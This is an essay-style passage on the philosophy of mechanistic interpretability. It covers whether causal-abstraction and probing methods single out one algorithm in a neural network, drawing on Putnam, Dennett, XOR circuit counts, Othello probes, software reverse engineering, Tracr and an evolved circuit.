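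In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir questions whether the mathematics is any more secure than the everyday content. We can't say which function some systems, like the gates above, compute until we have chosen how to group or label their states. Egan has not yet explained how she would deal with such cases, and Shagrir isn't convinced that she can be a realist about computation while deflating representation. The engineers who designed the chip made this choice for a neural network's arithmetic, but nobody has made it for a variable such as B₁, so the doubt still applies to the variables that interest interpretability researchers.

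### More than one real pattern

Dennett takes a position between Searle's and the realist's. Roughly, he thinks a pattern is real if we can predict the data from a description of it that is shorter than a list of every data point, even if some of the predictions are wrong.

It takes someone with a certain interest to look for a pattern, but people aren't free to see whatever pattern they like, because only some labels shorten the description of what a feature does. Suppose a feature is active on 20,000 of a million prompts. Picking out one prompt takes about 20 bits, so listing the active ones takes about 400,000 bits. If the rule "active when the prompt mentions a place in Texas" is right for all but 1,000 of the million prompts, we can state the rule and list its exceptions in little more than 20,000 bits. The label "types of fish" wouldn't shorten the description, because we would have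 to list almost every active prompt as an exception.

A different label might work just as well. "Places in Texas or the oil industry" might have only 600 exceptions, which would reduce the list to 12,000 bits but make the rule longer and harder to use. Dennett would say that both patterns are real and that no deeper fact has to decide between them. Endicott notes that Dennett takes computational patterns to exist but to be indeterminate, because they depend on the stance from which we interpret the system. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a researcher or a language model wrote the label. We can score any label on prompts its author hasn't seen, and two labels that score equally well may both be acceptable.

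The choice of label also affects what counts as an error. Under the simpler label, the feature makes a mistake when it is active on a prompt about oil in Norway, but under the longer one it is working correctly. The same is true of algorithms, as we saw when the equality network didn't match its gates. Geiger and colleagues point out that a slightly more complicated circuit could match such a network everywhere, and then there would be no misrepresentation. We can say that a network has made an internal mistake only if we prefer a description that fits it less exactly.

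Geiger and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for doing so. The first is that simpler algorithms may generally lead to better predictions, which is the kind of reason Dennett would give. The second is that the larger system may treat certain responses as errors and tend to correct them, which is closer to a selection theory. We could test the second reason on the imaginary feature by continuing the training. If the feature stopped responding to oil in Norway but still responded to Dallas and Houston, that would be some evidence that the Norwegian cases were errors relative to what the model was being trained to do, and not just relative to our label.

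## Do experiments single out one interpretation?

Dennett would accept two labels for one feature if both shortened its description about equally well. It would be a bigger problem if almost any algorithm could pass every test we might run on a network, because passing would then tell us very little. In 1988 Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem for physical systems in general, arguing that almost any of them implements any finite automaton if we choose a suitable mapping. A finite automaton is an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules.

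### From rocks to networks

An automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, goes through the sequence A, B, A, B. A rock also passes through a series of physical states, which are all different because its atoms never return to exactly the same arrangement. We can label the rock's states at four successive moments s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄. If "A" means "s₁ or s₃" and "B" means "s₂ or s₄", the rock has also gone through A, B, A, B. With other definitions, it has gone through any other sequence we like.

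David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an automaton's rules determine what it would do next from any of its states, including those it never enters, whereas we based the mapping for the rock on a single history. If somebody had kicked the rock, it would have entered states that the mapping doesn't cover. Chalmers also realised that requiring a system to follow the rules from every state is still too weak, since a rock with a clock and a dial would meet that requirement for any automaton without inputs. He therefore described computations whose states have several components. To implement one of these, a system must have a separate part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the components do.

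Causal abstraction has a similar requirement, because the algorithm has to predict the effects of interventions and not just one run. But it can allow more things to count as parts. The trained equality networks, for example, matched the gates only after a rotation. If we allow rotations, it isn't obvious why we should forbid more complicated translations, and Putnam's problem returns if the translation is complicated enough.

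### A rival to the gates

An alternative to the equality circuit starts by comparing x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄. The two circuits give the same output for every combination of binary inputs, because each outputs 1 exactly when an even number of inputs are 1.

The rival interpretation fails for the handmade network, whatever alignment map we use. The inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both leave all four units in the first hidden layer at zero. But x₁ equals x₃ only for the first input, so no function of these activations can determine whether x₁ and x₃ are equal.

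Suppose, though, that two of the weights are slightly off:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 0.999x₂), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − 0.999x₄).

A pair of ones now leaves a residue of 0.001 where it used to leave nothing. If we count an output below 0.005 as C = 1, the network still gets all sixteen binary inputs right. The output is at least 0.008 when exactly one pair is unequal and at most 0.00001 otherwise. But each input now produces a different pattern in the first hidden layer, and this is enough to build a map on which the rival passes every transplant:

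1. Number the sixteen patterns from 1 to 16, and describe the layer by four new coordinates, each of which equals the pattern's number.
2. Use a lookup table to read the rival's first variable from the first coordinate and its second variable from the second coordinate.
3. A transplant mixes coordinates from different inputs. For each new mixture, work out what the rival would answer, and pair the mixture with some unused pattern of activations that makes the network give that answer.

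For example, we can start with (0, 0, 0, 0) and transplant the rival's first variable from (1, 1, 0, 0), where x₁ and x₃ differ. The rival then gives C = 0. We can pair this mixture with the activations (2, 0, 0, 0), for which the network outputs 2 − 1.98 = 0.02. This also counts as C = 0, so the rival correctly predicts the effect of the transplant.

The activations (2, 0, 0, 0) have nothing to do with x₁ and x₃. We chose them because we had already worked out the rival's answer. We compare x₁ with x₃ ourselves when we construct the map, and the network provides only a way to produce either output.

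### The theorem

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that a construction of this kind works very widely. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- We can list the possible inputs one after another, as we can with strings of text.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, there are some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network is big enough for the algorithm, with a unit for each variable, in the right order, and at least one unit to spare in each layer.
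- The network already gives the correct answer to every input.

It follows that some invertible alignment map makes the algorithm predict the result of every interchange intervention or combination of them. The last assumption restricts this result to algorithms for a task that the network solves, so the paper's summary, "any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm", is broader than the result. Even with this restriction, far too many algorithms qualify. If Claude 3.5 Haiku satisfied the assumptions for questions about capitals, there would be one map on which it goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another on which it goes through an alphabetical list of cities.

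The paper proves that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption at the start of training, if we ignore rounding in real computers. The researchers also ran 1,280,000 inputs through a trained equality network and found no two that produced the same activations. Networks rarely discard information as completely as the handmade one does.

The proof shows only that a map exists. The map may be impossible to find, and it may be useless for inputs that we didn't consider when constructing it. The researchers call this a form of extreme overfitting, so they also tried to train such maps on examples and tested them on new examples.

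### Aligning networks that can't do the task

They compared simple maps, including rotations, with reversible neural networks, which can learn much more complicated maps. For the equality task, rotations could match the two-comparison algorithm to a trained network's early layers, but did much worse in the third layer. With the more complicated maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. A researcher who used only rotations might therefore have concluded that the network makes its comparisons early on, but the results from the more complicated maps give no reason to think so.

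In a particularly telling experiment, the researchers decided in advance which algorithm the network should follow. The task was to judge whether

(x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄) or (x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆).

One algorithm follows the formula as written, working out the two brackets and then combining them. Another checks x₃ = x₄ only once, checks whether at least one of the other pairs matches, and requires both conditions to hold. The researchers trained some networks with interventions so that the second hidden layer carried the intermediate results of one algorithm, then tested both algorithms on that layer. The table gives approximate interchange intervention accuracies.

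| Algorithm used in training | Same algorithm, rotation | Rival algorithm, rotation | Both algorithms, complicated map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two brackets | 100% | 75% | Almost no difference |
| One shared check | 100% | 65% | 100% |

Using rotations, the researchers could identify the algorithm they had trained into the network, but they could not do so using the more powerful maps.

They also tested language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. In the *indirect object identification* task, the model reads something like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the researchers could align the algorithm with models of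 every size. The alignment was 100% for models whose weights were still random.

A model with random weights can't identify indirect objects. But some activations will make it prefer "Juana" to "Kristi", others will do the opposite, and a powerful map can learn which are which. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, whereas here the map supplied the solution as well as the algorithm. A score of 100% for a trained model is therefore poor evidence if the same procedure gets 100% from a random one.

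One proposed algorithm for the equality task copies x₁ into an intermediate variable. The theorem suggests that some map should fit this algorithm, but accuracy stayed near 50%, about the same as guessing. When the researchers used only 1,000 training examples, a map could fit more than 99% of them, presumably by memorising them. With the usual 1,280,000 examples, accuracy never exceeded 55%, even on the training examples.

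### Forty-five thousand explanations of XOR

A similar problem arises even without complicated maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output to compute XOR, which is 1 when the inputs differ. The network was small enough that they could search exhaustively for explanations in two ways.

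In the search that began with circuits, they tested each subnetwork connecting the inputs to the output by removing the rest of the network, and found 85 that still gave every answer correctly. For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to divide each unit's activations into 0s and 1s so that the unit acted as a logic gate on the units before it. The circuits had 45,543 such interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each, not counting versions that only swap 0 and 1.

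Some competing interpretations can arise in the same way as the two readings of Shagrir's three-level gate. A unit with a middle level of activation can be read as an OR gate or an AND gate, depending on whether we count the middle level as high or low.

In the search that began with algorithms, the criterion was stricter. Méloux and colleagues took two formulas for XOR:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
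- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two formulas describe different processes. In the first, "A or B" is true for three of the four possible inputs, while each bracket in the second is true for only one. For each formula, the researchers looked for ways to map its intermediate steps onto groups of units, and accepted only mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They found 159, including at least one for each formula.

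As the hidden layers widened from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search for circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search for algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping from an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training the same network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This suggests that a network that performs more tasks has fewer possible explanations, though a language model also has vastly more units, which may increase the number.

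Some of these explanations can be true together. Each of the 85 circuits passed a test showing that it could do the job without the rest of the network, and more than one circuit can do that, just as a plane may be able to fly on either of its engines. The circuits conflict only if we say that each is *the* circuit that the whole network relies on, and to test that we would also have to see what happens when we remove it. The two formulas for XOR are harder to reconcile, at least if each is supposed to be the complete algorithm.

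Méloux and colleagues conclude that current criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation, but they don't insist that we need one. If we only want to predict or control a network, several explanations may work equally well, much as physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If we do want a unique explanation, they doubt that preferring the smallest circuit will be enough, since it would be odd to reject an entirely different account because it contains one more unit. They suggest stricter tests that also account for the components an explanation leaves out.

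### Many interpretations, but whose?

These results do not by themselves support Searle's view that computation exists only relative to an observer, because having many interpretations is different from depending on an interpreter. Two routes from a hotel to the station can be equally short even if nobody ever walks them. Nor would finding a single interpretation show that it is independent of people. A twenty-pound note has just one face value, but it has that value only because people have agreed on it.

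Each of the 159 mappings has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, regardless of what anyone thinks about it, and many other mappings do not. Finding so many casts doubt on the idea that there is a single algorithm that the network uses. Searle's argument would apply even if there were only one mapping, because he would still say that someone had to treat the activations as symbols.

We also have to distinguish interpretations that no fact could separate from those we haven't separated yet. When the researchers trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, they could no longer find an alignment for the random Pythia model. For the fully trained model, the complicated map still worked perfectly and a rotation did reasonably well. The random and trained models had tied earlier only because the same names were used for training and testing the map.

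### When two interpretations are the same

To count interpretations, we have to decide when two of them are the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if exactly the same networks implement them. By this definition, relabelling doesn't create a new interpretation, because any network that implements the equality circuit with 1 for "same" also implements it with 1 for "different".

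But the proposal can't replace restrictions on maps. If every algorithm for a task fitted every network that solved it, all those algorithms would have the same implementations, and sorting a list would be equivalent to counting its members. The paper defines interpretations relative to a chosen level of description because a definition that ignores the level has pathological results.

To compare two networks in practice, the researchers make variants of each by altering components that don't seem to matter for the task. They then check whether each network's activations resemble those of its own variant more closely than those of the other network. They do this in both directions, *n* times each. If *s* is the number of times that a network is at least as close to its own variant, the score is

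congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the networks share an interpretation, their own variants should be closer about half the time, so s is about n and the score is close to 1. If their own variants are always closer, s is 2n and the score is 0.

The researchers tried this on six handmade transformers that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. Scores were high for variants of the same transformer, averaged 0.43 between the different sorting methods, and fell to 0.01 between sorting and counting. On indirect object identification, where earlier work had found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia models, scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

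With this method, we can learn that two networks probably work in the same way before we know what that way is. If a small model and a large one share an interpretation, researchers could study the small one. However, the method measures resemblance by how well a *linear* map can turn one network's activations into the other's. Making the variants also requires knowing which components don't matter, and the 85 circuits for XOR show that there may be more than one answer. The method works well on the handmade examples, but it relies on some of the choices we might have hoped it would settle.

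### "Black" and "white", "mine" and "yours"

A network trained on the board game Othello shows how restricting the map can help. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs, one playing black and the other white. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. In work published in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules, then tested whether its activations contained the state of the board. A linear probe did poorly at predicting whether a square was black, white or empty, but a non-linear one did well, so they concluded that the model had a non-linear representation of the board.

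Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues instead trained linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and the probes did well. They could also change the model's activations along the corresponding directions to make it predict moves that would be legal on the altered board.

The two vocabularies contain the same information, as long as we know whose turn it is. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, and let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then

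c = m × t.

Even if we can read both m and t along directions in the activations, a linear probe can't get c from them. It would need a weighted sum a·m + b·t + d that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. A disc is black when m and t are both 1 or both −1. The sums for these two cases add up to 2d, so d would have to be positive. For white discs, m and t have opposite signs, and the two sums again add up to 2d, so d would also have to be negative, which is a contradiction. A non-linear probe can get c by multiplying m by t.

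This explains why linear probes did so poorly at recovering colours while non-linear probes did so well. "Mine" and "yours" also suit the task better, because the rule for legal moves is then the same for both players. If Li and colleagues had used only non-linear probes, they would have had little sign that another vocabulary fitted the network better. The linear probe's poor result was evidence against the labels "black" and "white" rather than against the board being represented linearly.

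The discs can be accurately described either as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". Someone who wants to draw the board for a newspaper needs to know which discs are black, and can work it out from the activations. But the network's later layers seem to use the distinction between "mine" and "yours" more directly, regardless of which description a person needs.

### Which maps should count?

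*Linearity* is the most popular restriction. A later layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can readily use information that lies along a direction, but may not be able to use information that we need another neural network to extract. Linear maps also distinguished the rival algorithms in the experiment with brackets. But a search limited to linear maps would miss how some networks encode information. Geiger and colleagues describe work by Róbert Csordás and colleagues on small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, a direction in the activations encoded each symbol, and the order of magnitude encoded the symbol's position in the sequence.

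For large language models, the evidence is more favourable to linearity. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had turned out to be non-linear. This depends partly on the definition of "linear". Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* counts as non-linear. Geiger and colleagues count it as linear but multi-dimensional, because the circle lies in a plane.

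Requiring linearity wouldn't guarantee a unique interpretation anyway. The search for XOR circuits found tens of thousands of interpretations, even though each variable was just a division of a single unit's activations, which is simpler than most rotations.

A more flexible restriction is *simplicity*, which allows complicated maps but gives them less weight, so we can compare maps of different complexity without choosing one beforehand. In the largest Pythia model tested, the most complicated map worked almost perfectly throughout training. Simpler maps began to succeed only as training went on, and the results for linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance. Finding the simplest map that works therefore seems to show something about training that we can't see from the most complicated map alone.

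It is hard to say how much added accuracy justifies a given amount of added complexity. Researchers had the same argument about probes, since a powerful probe can learn a property that the network never computed. They proposed controls for memorisation and measures of description length, but didn't settle on a rule. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* doesn't offer one either. It tentatively favours the linear account of the Pythia model but acknowledges that it can't justify this formally, and it recommends deciding case by case.

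Geiger and colleagues prefer to judge a map by whether it helps predict unseen behaviour. They don't think the theorem refutes causal abstraction. It gives a way to control a network through concepts people understand, and on James Woodward's influential account of causal explanation, such control is a mark of a good explanation. They are even inclined to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever an invertible map of the right kind exists. But they deny that every such map explains how a system will deal with new cases.

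They illustrate this with another circuit for the equality task. Its variable D₁ records whether the first pair matches. Its other variable, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the circuit's output copies it. We can calculate whether the second pair matches as XNOR(D₁, D₂). For example, if the first pair doesn't match and the final answer is "no", then the second pair must match. So there is an invertible map from this circuit to the usual one with three gates. But no single part of this circuit compares the second pair. To change the first pair's result without changing the second's, we would have to set D₁ and also replace the rule for D₂.

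If a child solved the task like this, Geiger and colleagues would hesitate to explain her success by saying that she represents whether the two faces match. The difference would matter in their test with arrows, because a child who had learned a separate comparison for the second pair could reuse it, while one who had learned only a rule for all four objects might have to learn a new rule. Researchers usually see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, and tasks such as summarising a text have no complete list of cases, so an explanation that covers only the cases already tested is of little use. Huang and colleagues successfully predicted right answers on unfamiliar inputs, which shows that explanations using linear maps can sometimes extend beyond the tested cases.

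The rival circuit for our leaky equality network fails this test. On binary inputs, it correctly predicted every answer and the result of every transplant. Now suppose we add a third shape, written as 2, and try the input (1, 2, 0, 0). The original circuit gives C = 0 because the first pair is unequal and the second is equal. The rival gives C = 1 because 1 differs from 0 and 2 differs from 0. The network outputs 0.01, which counts as C = 0, so this one input is enough to reject the rival.

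This seems the best of the three restrictions, because it gives us a reason to care about the other two. We have reason to insist on linear or simple maps only where they tend to keep working on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues accept that different restrictions may suit brains and artificial networks. But prediction won't always leave just one candidate. When the researchers tested the trained Pythia model on new names, both a rotation and a complicated map did fairly well. Two algorithms could also, in principle, agree on every input and intervention anyone ever tries.

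What the investigator wants to predict also matters, because it determines which inputs and differences count. Someone who wants to make the random Pythia model produce particular names from a fixed list can use the map that scored 100%, although it would be useless for a new list. Someone comparing the handmade transformers may or may not care which way they sort their lists. Once the investigator has settled on a purpose, they still have to run the experiment to find out which interpretations pass, and they can't choose the result.

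## Does the comparison with a designed machine hold for a trained network?

Interpretability researchers often describe their work as reverse engineering, a term that comes from taking apart programs and devices that somebody designed. This comparison affects which conclusions they feel entitled to draw. If several interpretations of an ordinary computer program passed every test, we could still ask the programmer which one she intended, but nobody could answer that question about a trained network.

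### Programs and networks

In 2022 Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, set out the comparison in detail. Before a program runs, a compiler usually translates what the programmers wrote into a *binary*, a long list of numbers that a processor can run but that people find very hard to read. A reverse engineer starts from the binary and tries to work out what the program does. Olah pairs the things she deals with and the parts of a neural network:

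| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Parameters (mainly the weights) |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Architecture |
| Memory | Activations |
| Variable, or location in memory | Neuron or direction |

The same architecture can translate French or write poems depending on its weights, just as a processor can run a game or a spreadsheet depending on the binary. The activations change as the calculation proceeds, like the contents of memory. Olah considers this second comparison the most important. A line of code such as "y = x + 5" is hard to interpret without knowing what x and y are, since they could be prices before and after postage, or two temperatures. A binary usually contains no variable names, so a reverse engineer has to decide which parts of memory make up one variable, and then what that variable stands for. Someone studying a network has to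 divide up the activations in the same way, and Olah thinks this is arguably the central task of interpretability.

Olah also uses the comparison to argue that understanding a network is possible. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their size. A program that takes 100 on/off inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is too many to try. But a program that counts how many inputs are on takes only a few lines, and anyone who understands those lines knows what it will do in every case. The weights are likewise a finite description of what a network does on every input. There may be hundreds of billions of weights, but Olah points out that compiled operating systems are also very large, and people often manage to understand them eventually. He expects interpretability to be at least as hard as understanding those systems.

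This is a good reason to study the weights and activations as well as the behaviour, but the example of operating systems proves less than it seems to. People can understand an operating system partly because programmers had to keep each piece simple enough to write and correct. A reverse engineer therefore knows from the start that a readable version exists or once existed. A trained network's weights never had a readable version, and there may not be one to find.

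### How reverse engineers work

Neel Nanda, who led the work on "mine" and "yours" in Othello, discussed the comparison with Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware, and published his notes as *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Nanda had imagined that reverse engineers aim to recover the whole source code, but Yona told him that this is extremely hard and rarely the goal. Beginners try to follow every detail, while experts make educated guesses about what a program is doing and look closely only at the parts that matter to them.

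Suppose someone wants to find the code in Photoshop that checks the serial number. A wrong number makes a message pop up, so she sets the program to pause wherever it could open such a message, enters a wrong number, and sees where it stops. She can then trace which code led there. She might also find a block of code that does a lot of floating-point multiplication, which is rare in most programs. If the code that handles images uses this block, the block probably decompresses them.

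These shortcuts rely on knowledge from outside the binary. The reverse engineer knows that programs often store images in compressed form, and roughly how a programmer would write the code to decompress them. Yona recommends thinking like the programmer and asking which of several possible methods the programmer would have chosen. Software usually represents its inputs in standard ways that a reverse engineer already knows, but finding out how a network represents anything takes a great deal of work, a difference the notes record as a "big disanalogy".

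Nanda suggests that researchers could make up for this by studying a behaviour in a small network, learning to recognise the pattern of activity behind it, and then looking for the same pattern in a large one. They would rely on what trained networks have in common instead of on programmers' habits. This works only if training produces similar solutions in both networks, which is uncertain because GPT-2 and Pythia models seem to identify indirect objects in different ways.

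### What a designer provides

A designer usually begins with a specification of what the machine should do. A trained network has a training objective instead, which gives each output a score. The objective is much less informative than a specification because it doesn't constrain anything that leaves the score unchanged. An engineer may reject a bridge that stands up for the wrong reasons, but training can't reject a network for reaching good answers by an unusual method unless the method affects the score.

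The designer of a machine also decides what its states mean. The maker of a digital thermometer chooses a number to stand for 20 degrees and may write this down in a manual. In a language model, people decided which number stands for which token at the input and output, but nobody chose meanings for the states in between. If selection theories of content are right, training can give these states a function, which would be a substitute of sorts for an intended meaning. But we couldn't find out what that function is by asking someone or consulting a manual.

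We can say that a designed machine is malfunctioning because it has a specification. If a calculator displays 2 + 2 = 5, we can use its blueprint to find out whether a part failed or the designer made a mistake. When a network outputs the wrong capital, usually nothing has failed in this sense, since the weights are the ones training produced and the chip multiplied them correctly. The answer is wrong by the standard of the task, but no blueprint specifies what each step inside the network should have done. We can locate the error only after choosing an account of how the network is supposed to work, as with the equality network that didn't quite match its gates.

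Finally, designers keep parts separate so that somebody can repair or replace one without upsetting the others. The architecture of a transformer separates layers and attention heads, but training doesn't aim at easy repair and needn't give each component a single job. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for more than 100 features of text in seven Pythia models, using probes that each read a limited number of neurons. In the early layers, they found many neurons that each responded to a large collection of unrelated phrases, and the models seemed to detect a compound such as "social security" through a combination of these neurons. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed to be dedicated to a single broader property, such as whether the text is Python code, although Gurnee and colleagues say that their methods can't establish this conclusively.

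Olah had expected some separation of this kind because a network's activation functions act on each neuron individually, which may encourage features to line up with neurons. Similarly, processors have operations that act on whole bytes, which encourages programmers to keep each piece of information in its own byte. He acknowledged that many neurons don't line up with features in this way. He also thinks that understanding a program requires separate variables, while separate modules are a convenience. If he is right, we could still understand a network without tidy modules, provided that its activations divide into parts we can understand one at a time. These parts could be directions instead of neurons.

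### Written by people, filled in by data

People do design a good deal of a neural network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* lists four ingredients, all of them explicit: the architecture, the data, the objective and the learning rule. A simple version of the learning rule is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ),

where θₜ stands for all the weights after t steps, L is the loss that training tries to reduce, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of each step.

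Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight w. In the training data, the input 1 goes with the output 3, so we use the loss (w − 3)². If w starts at 1 and the learning rate η is 0.1, the slope of the loss is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4, and the first step changes w to 1 − 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4. After many steps, w is very close to 3. People wrote the rule for updating w, but the value 3 came from the data. A large language model has billions of weights that got their values in roughly this way, from more text than one person could read.

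Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, conclude that we understand networks much better through the code people wrote than through the trained weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can learn what those lines do. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain in a comparable way how it tells a cat from a dog. They suggest that a useful description of a trained network should let us write the network directly, without training, which is a demanding test.

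They doubt that such a description exists for many tasks, because the world may be too complicated to summarise. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often carry them and that a red one features in a famous song. We couldn't derive these facts from any short principle. A network that does as well as people on a wide range of tasks has to store a vast number of such details.

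This argument is stronger against explaining a whole network than against explaining one of its mechanisms. A telephone directory is also a long list of unrelated details, but anyone can learn how to look up a number in it. It may be impossible to compress facts like Austin being the capital of Texas and Sacramento the capital of California, but the process that goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital may be fairly simple. Understanding that process doesn't require being able to rebuild the network, just as Yona's reverse engineers don't need the whole source code.

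The learning rule also leaves important questions open. It stays the same when we replace the data, and two networks trained with the same code can end up with different mechanisms. To learn why one of them names the wrong capital, we have to look at that network. Lillicrap and Kording are more convincing when they say that the learning rule, architecture and loss are more useful for making changes, since an engineer who knows them can train a better network for a new task without understanding any of the weights.

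### Neuroscience on a games console

If the methods that researchers use on brains and networks reveal mechanisms, they should also work on a machine whose mechanism we already know. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this with the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor closely related to the one in the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had reconstructed the connections between the chip's 3,510 transistors from microscope photographs, so Jonas and Kording could simulate every transistor. They had the simulated chip start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analysed it as neuroscientists analyse a brain.

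Engineers understand this processor at every level. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding the contents of two registers. The adder consists of logic gates, which consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the standard methods would lead towards this description.

Researchers disabled a microprocessor's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. It would be a mistake to call one of these the "Donkey Kong transistor", because they belonged to general-purpose parts such as adders, which one game happened to need while starting up.

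The researchers also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, much as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to a certain kind of image. They found several with a strong preference, but they knew from the processor's design that none of the five they present was directly related to the pixel's brightness. They also tested whether earlier activity in one region helped predict later activity in another. The results correctly suggested that the registers affect the accumulator, where the processor keeps the results of its arithmetic. But in Pitfall the test missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it falsely indicated communication between two independent parts of the decoder.

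"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" summarises the activity of all the processor's transistors with a few underlying signals. Some of these signals matched the processor's clock, and another matched the line that switches between reading and writing memory. These were real variables in the design, but finding them did little to show how the processor processes information.

These results are a warning for interpretability, because researchers in both fields commonly disable components and label them by the inputs they respond to. But the results damage Olah's comparison less than they may seem to. In his table, the processor corresponds to the architecture, and the games correspond to the weights. To learn how Donkey Kong works, a reverse engineer would read the game's code rather than search the transistors. The study's only intervention was also to disable transistors.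 As we saw with latent thoughts, we learn less from this than from replacing one value with another and predicting what will change.

Jonas and Kording could tell that "Donkey Kong transistor" was a mistaken label because they knew the chip's design. They could also have found the mistake by testing more games, since the label predicts that the transistor won't matter for anything else, which they think is unlikely. Researchers have no such design to check a label against when they study a trained network, but they can still reject a bad label by testing its predictions on new cases.

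### A program compiled into weights

We can know which program a neural network implements if we write the program first. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond roughly to what MLPs and attention heads can do.

One of their programs calculates, for each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the text "xacx", it works as follows:

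1. An MLP checks whether each letter is an "x", which gives 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. An attention head averages these values over all positions up to the current one, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The compiler gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream and records what they stand for. For example, it reserves one dimension for the variable that indicates whether a letter is "x". This transformer's internal states have intended meanings, just as a thermometer's do. If a researcher claims that this dimension represents vowels, the program shows that the designers didn't intend that. Other algorithms may still fit the same weights, as the experiments on XOR suggest, but we can tell which one the designers intended.

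Lindner and colleagues then let training alter their design. The compiled transformers use space wastefully, so the researchers trained one additional matrix to squeeze the residual stream into fewer dimensions, and kept all the other weights fixed. The quantity they minimised was

error in the output + difference from the original model's layers,

so training penalised the compressed model for departing from the original on the inside as well as for giving wrong answers. In the program that counts "x"s, 6 dimensions did essentially as well as the original 14. The compressed model kept the variables it needed mostly separate, and dropped information about which *other* letters were present.

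The compressed version of a program for sorting numbers sorted almost perfectly, but the average similarity between its layers and those of the original was only about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The difference came from the variable for each number's final position. The compiler had given every possible position its own dimension, so the third of four positions was (0, 0, 1, 0). The compressed model seemed to store the position as a quantity in a single dimension.

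If that is right, the model still represented the position, as intended, but in a different form, so someone who relied on the compiler's notes would look for the wrong thing. This happened even though the model started from a human design, training could change only one matrix, and the objective favored staying close to the original. An ordinary language model starts from random weights and has no such constraints, so we should expect it to agree even less with what a programmer would have written.

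Lindner and colleagues therefore recommend treating compiled models as a minimum test for interpretability methods. A method that can't recover the program from a compiled model is unlikely to do well on a trained network. But a method that succeeds may have relied on the compiled model's neat arrangement of variables, which trained networks don't share. RASP also can't describe how real models raise or lower the probabilities of different words.

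### A circuit that evolved

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes an electronic circuit that is much further from anything a person would design. Thompson used a chip made of small cells that software can configure as logic gates and connect in different ways. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using 100 cells in a corner of the chip and no clock. This is hard because each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while a single cycle of either tone lasts about a hundred thousand times as long or more.

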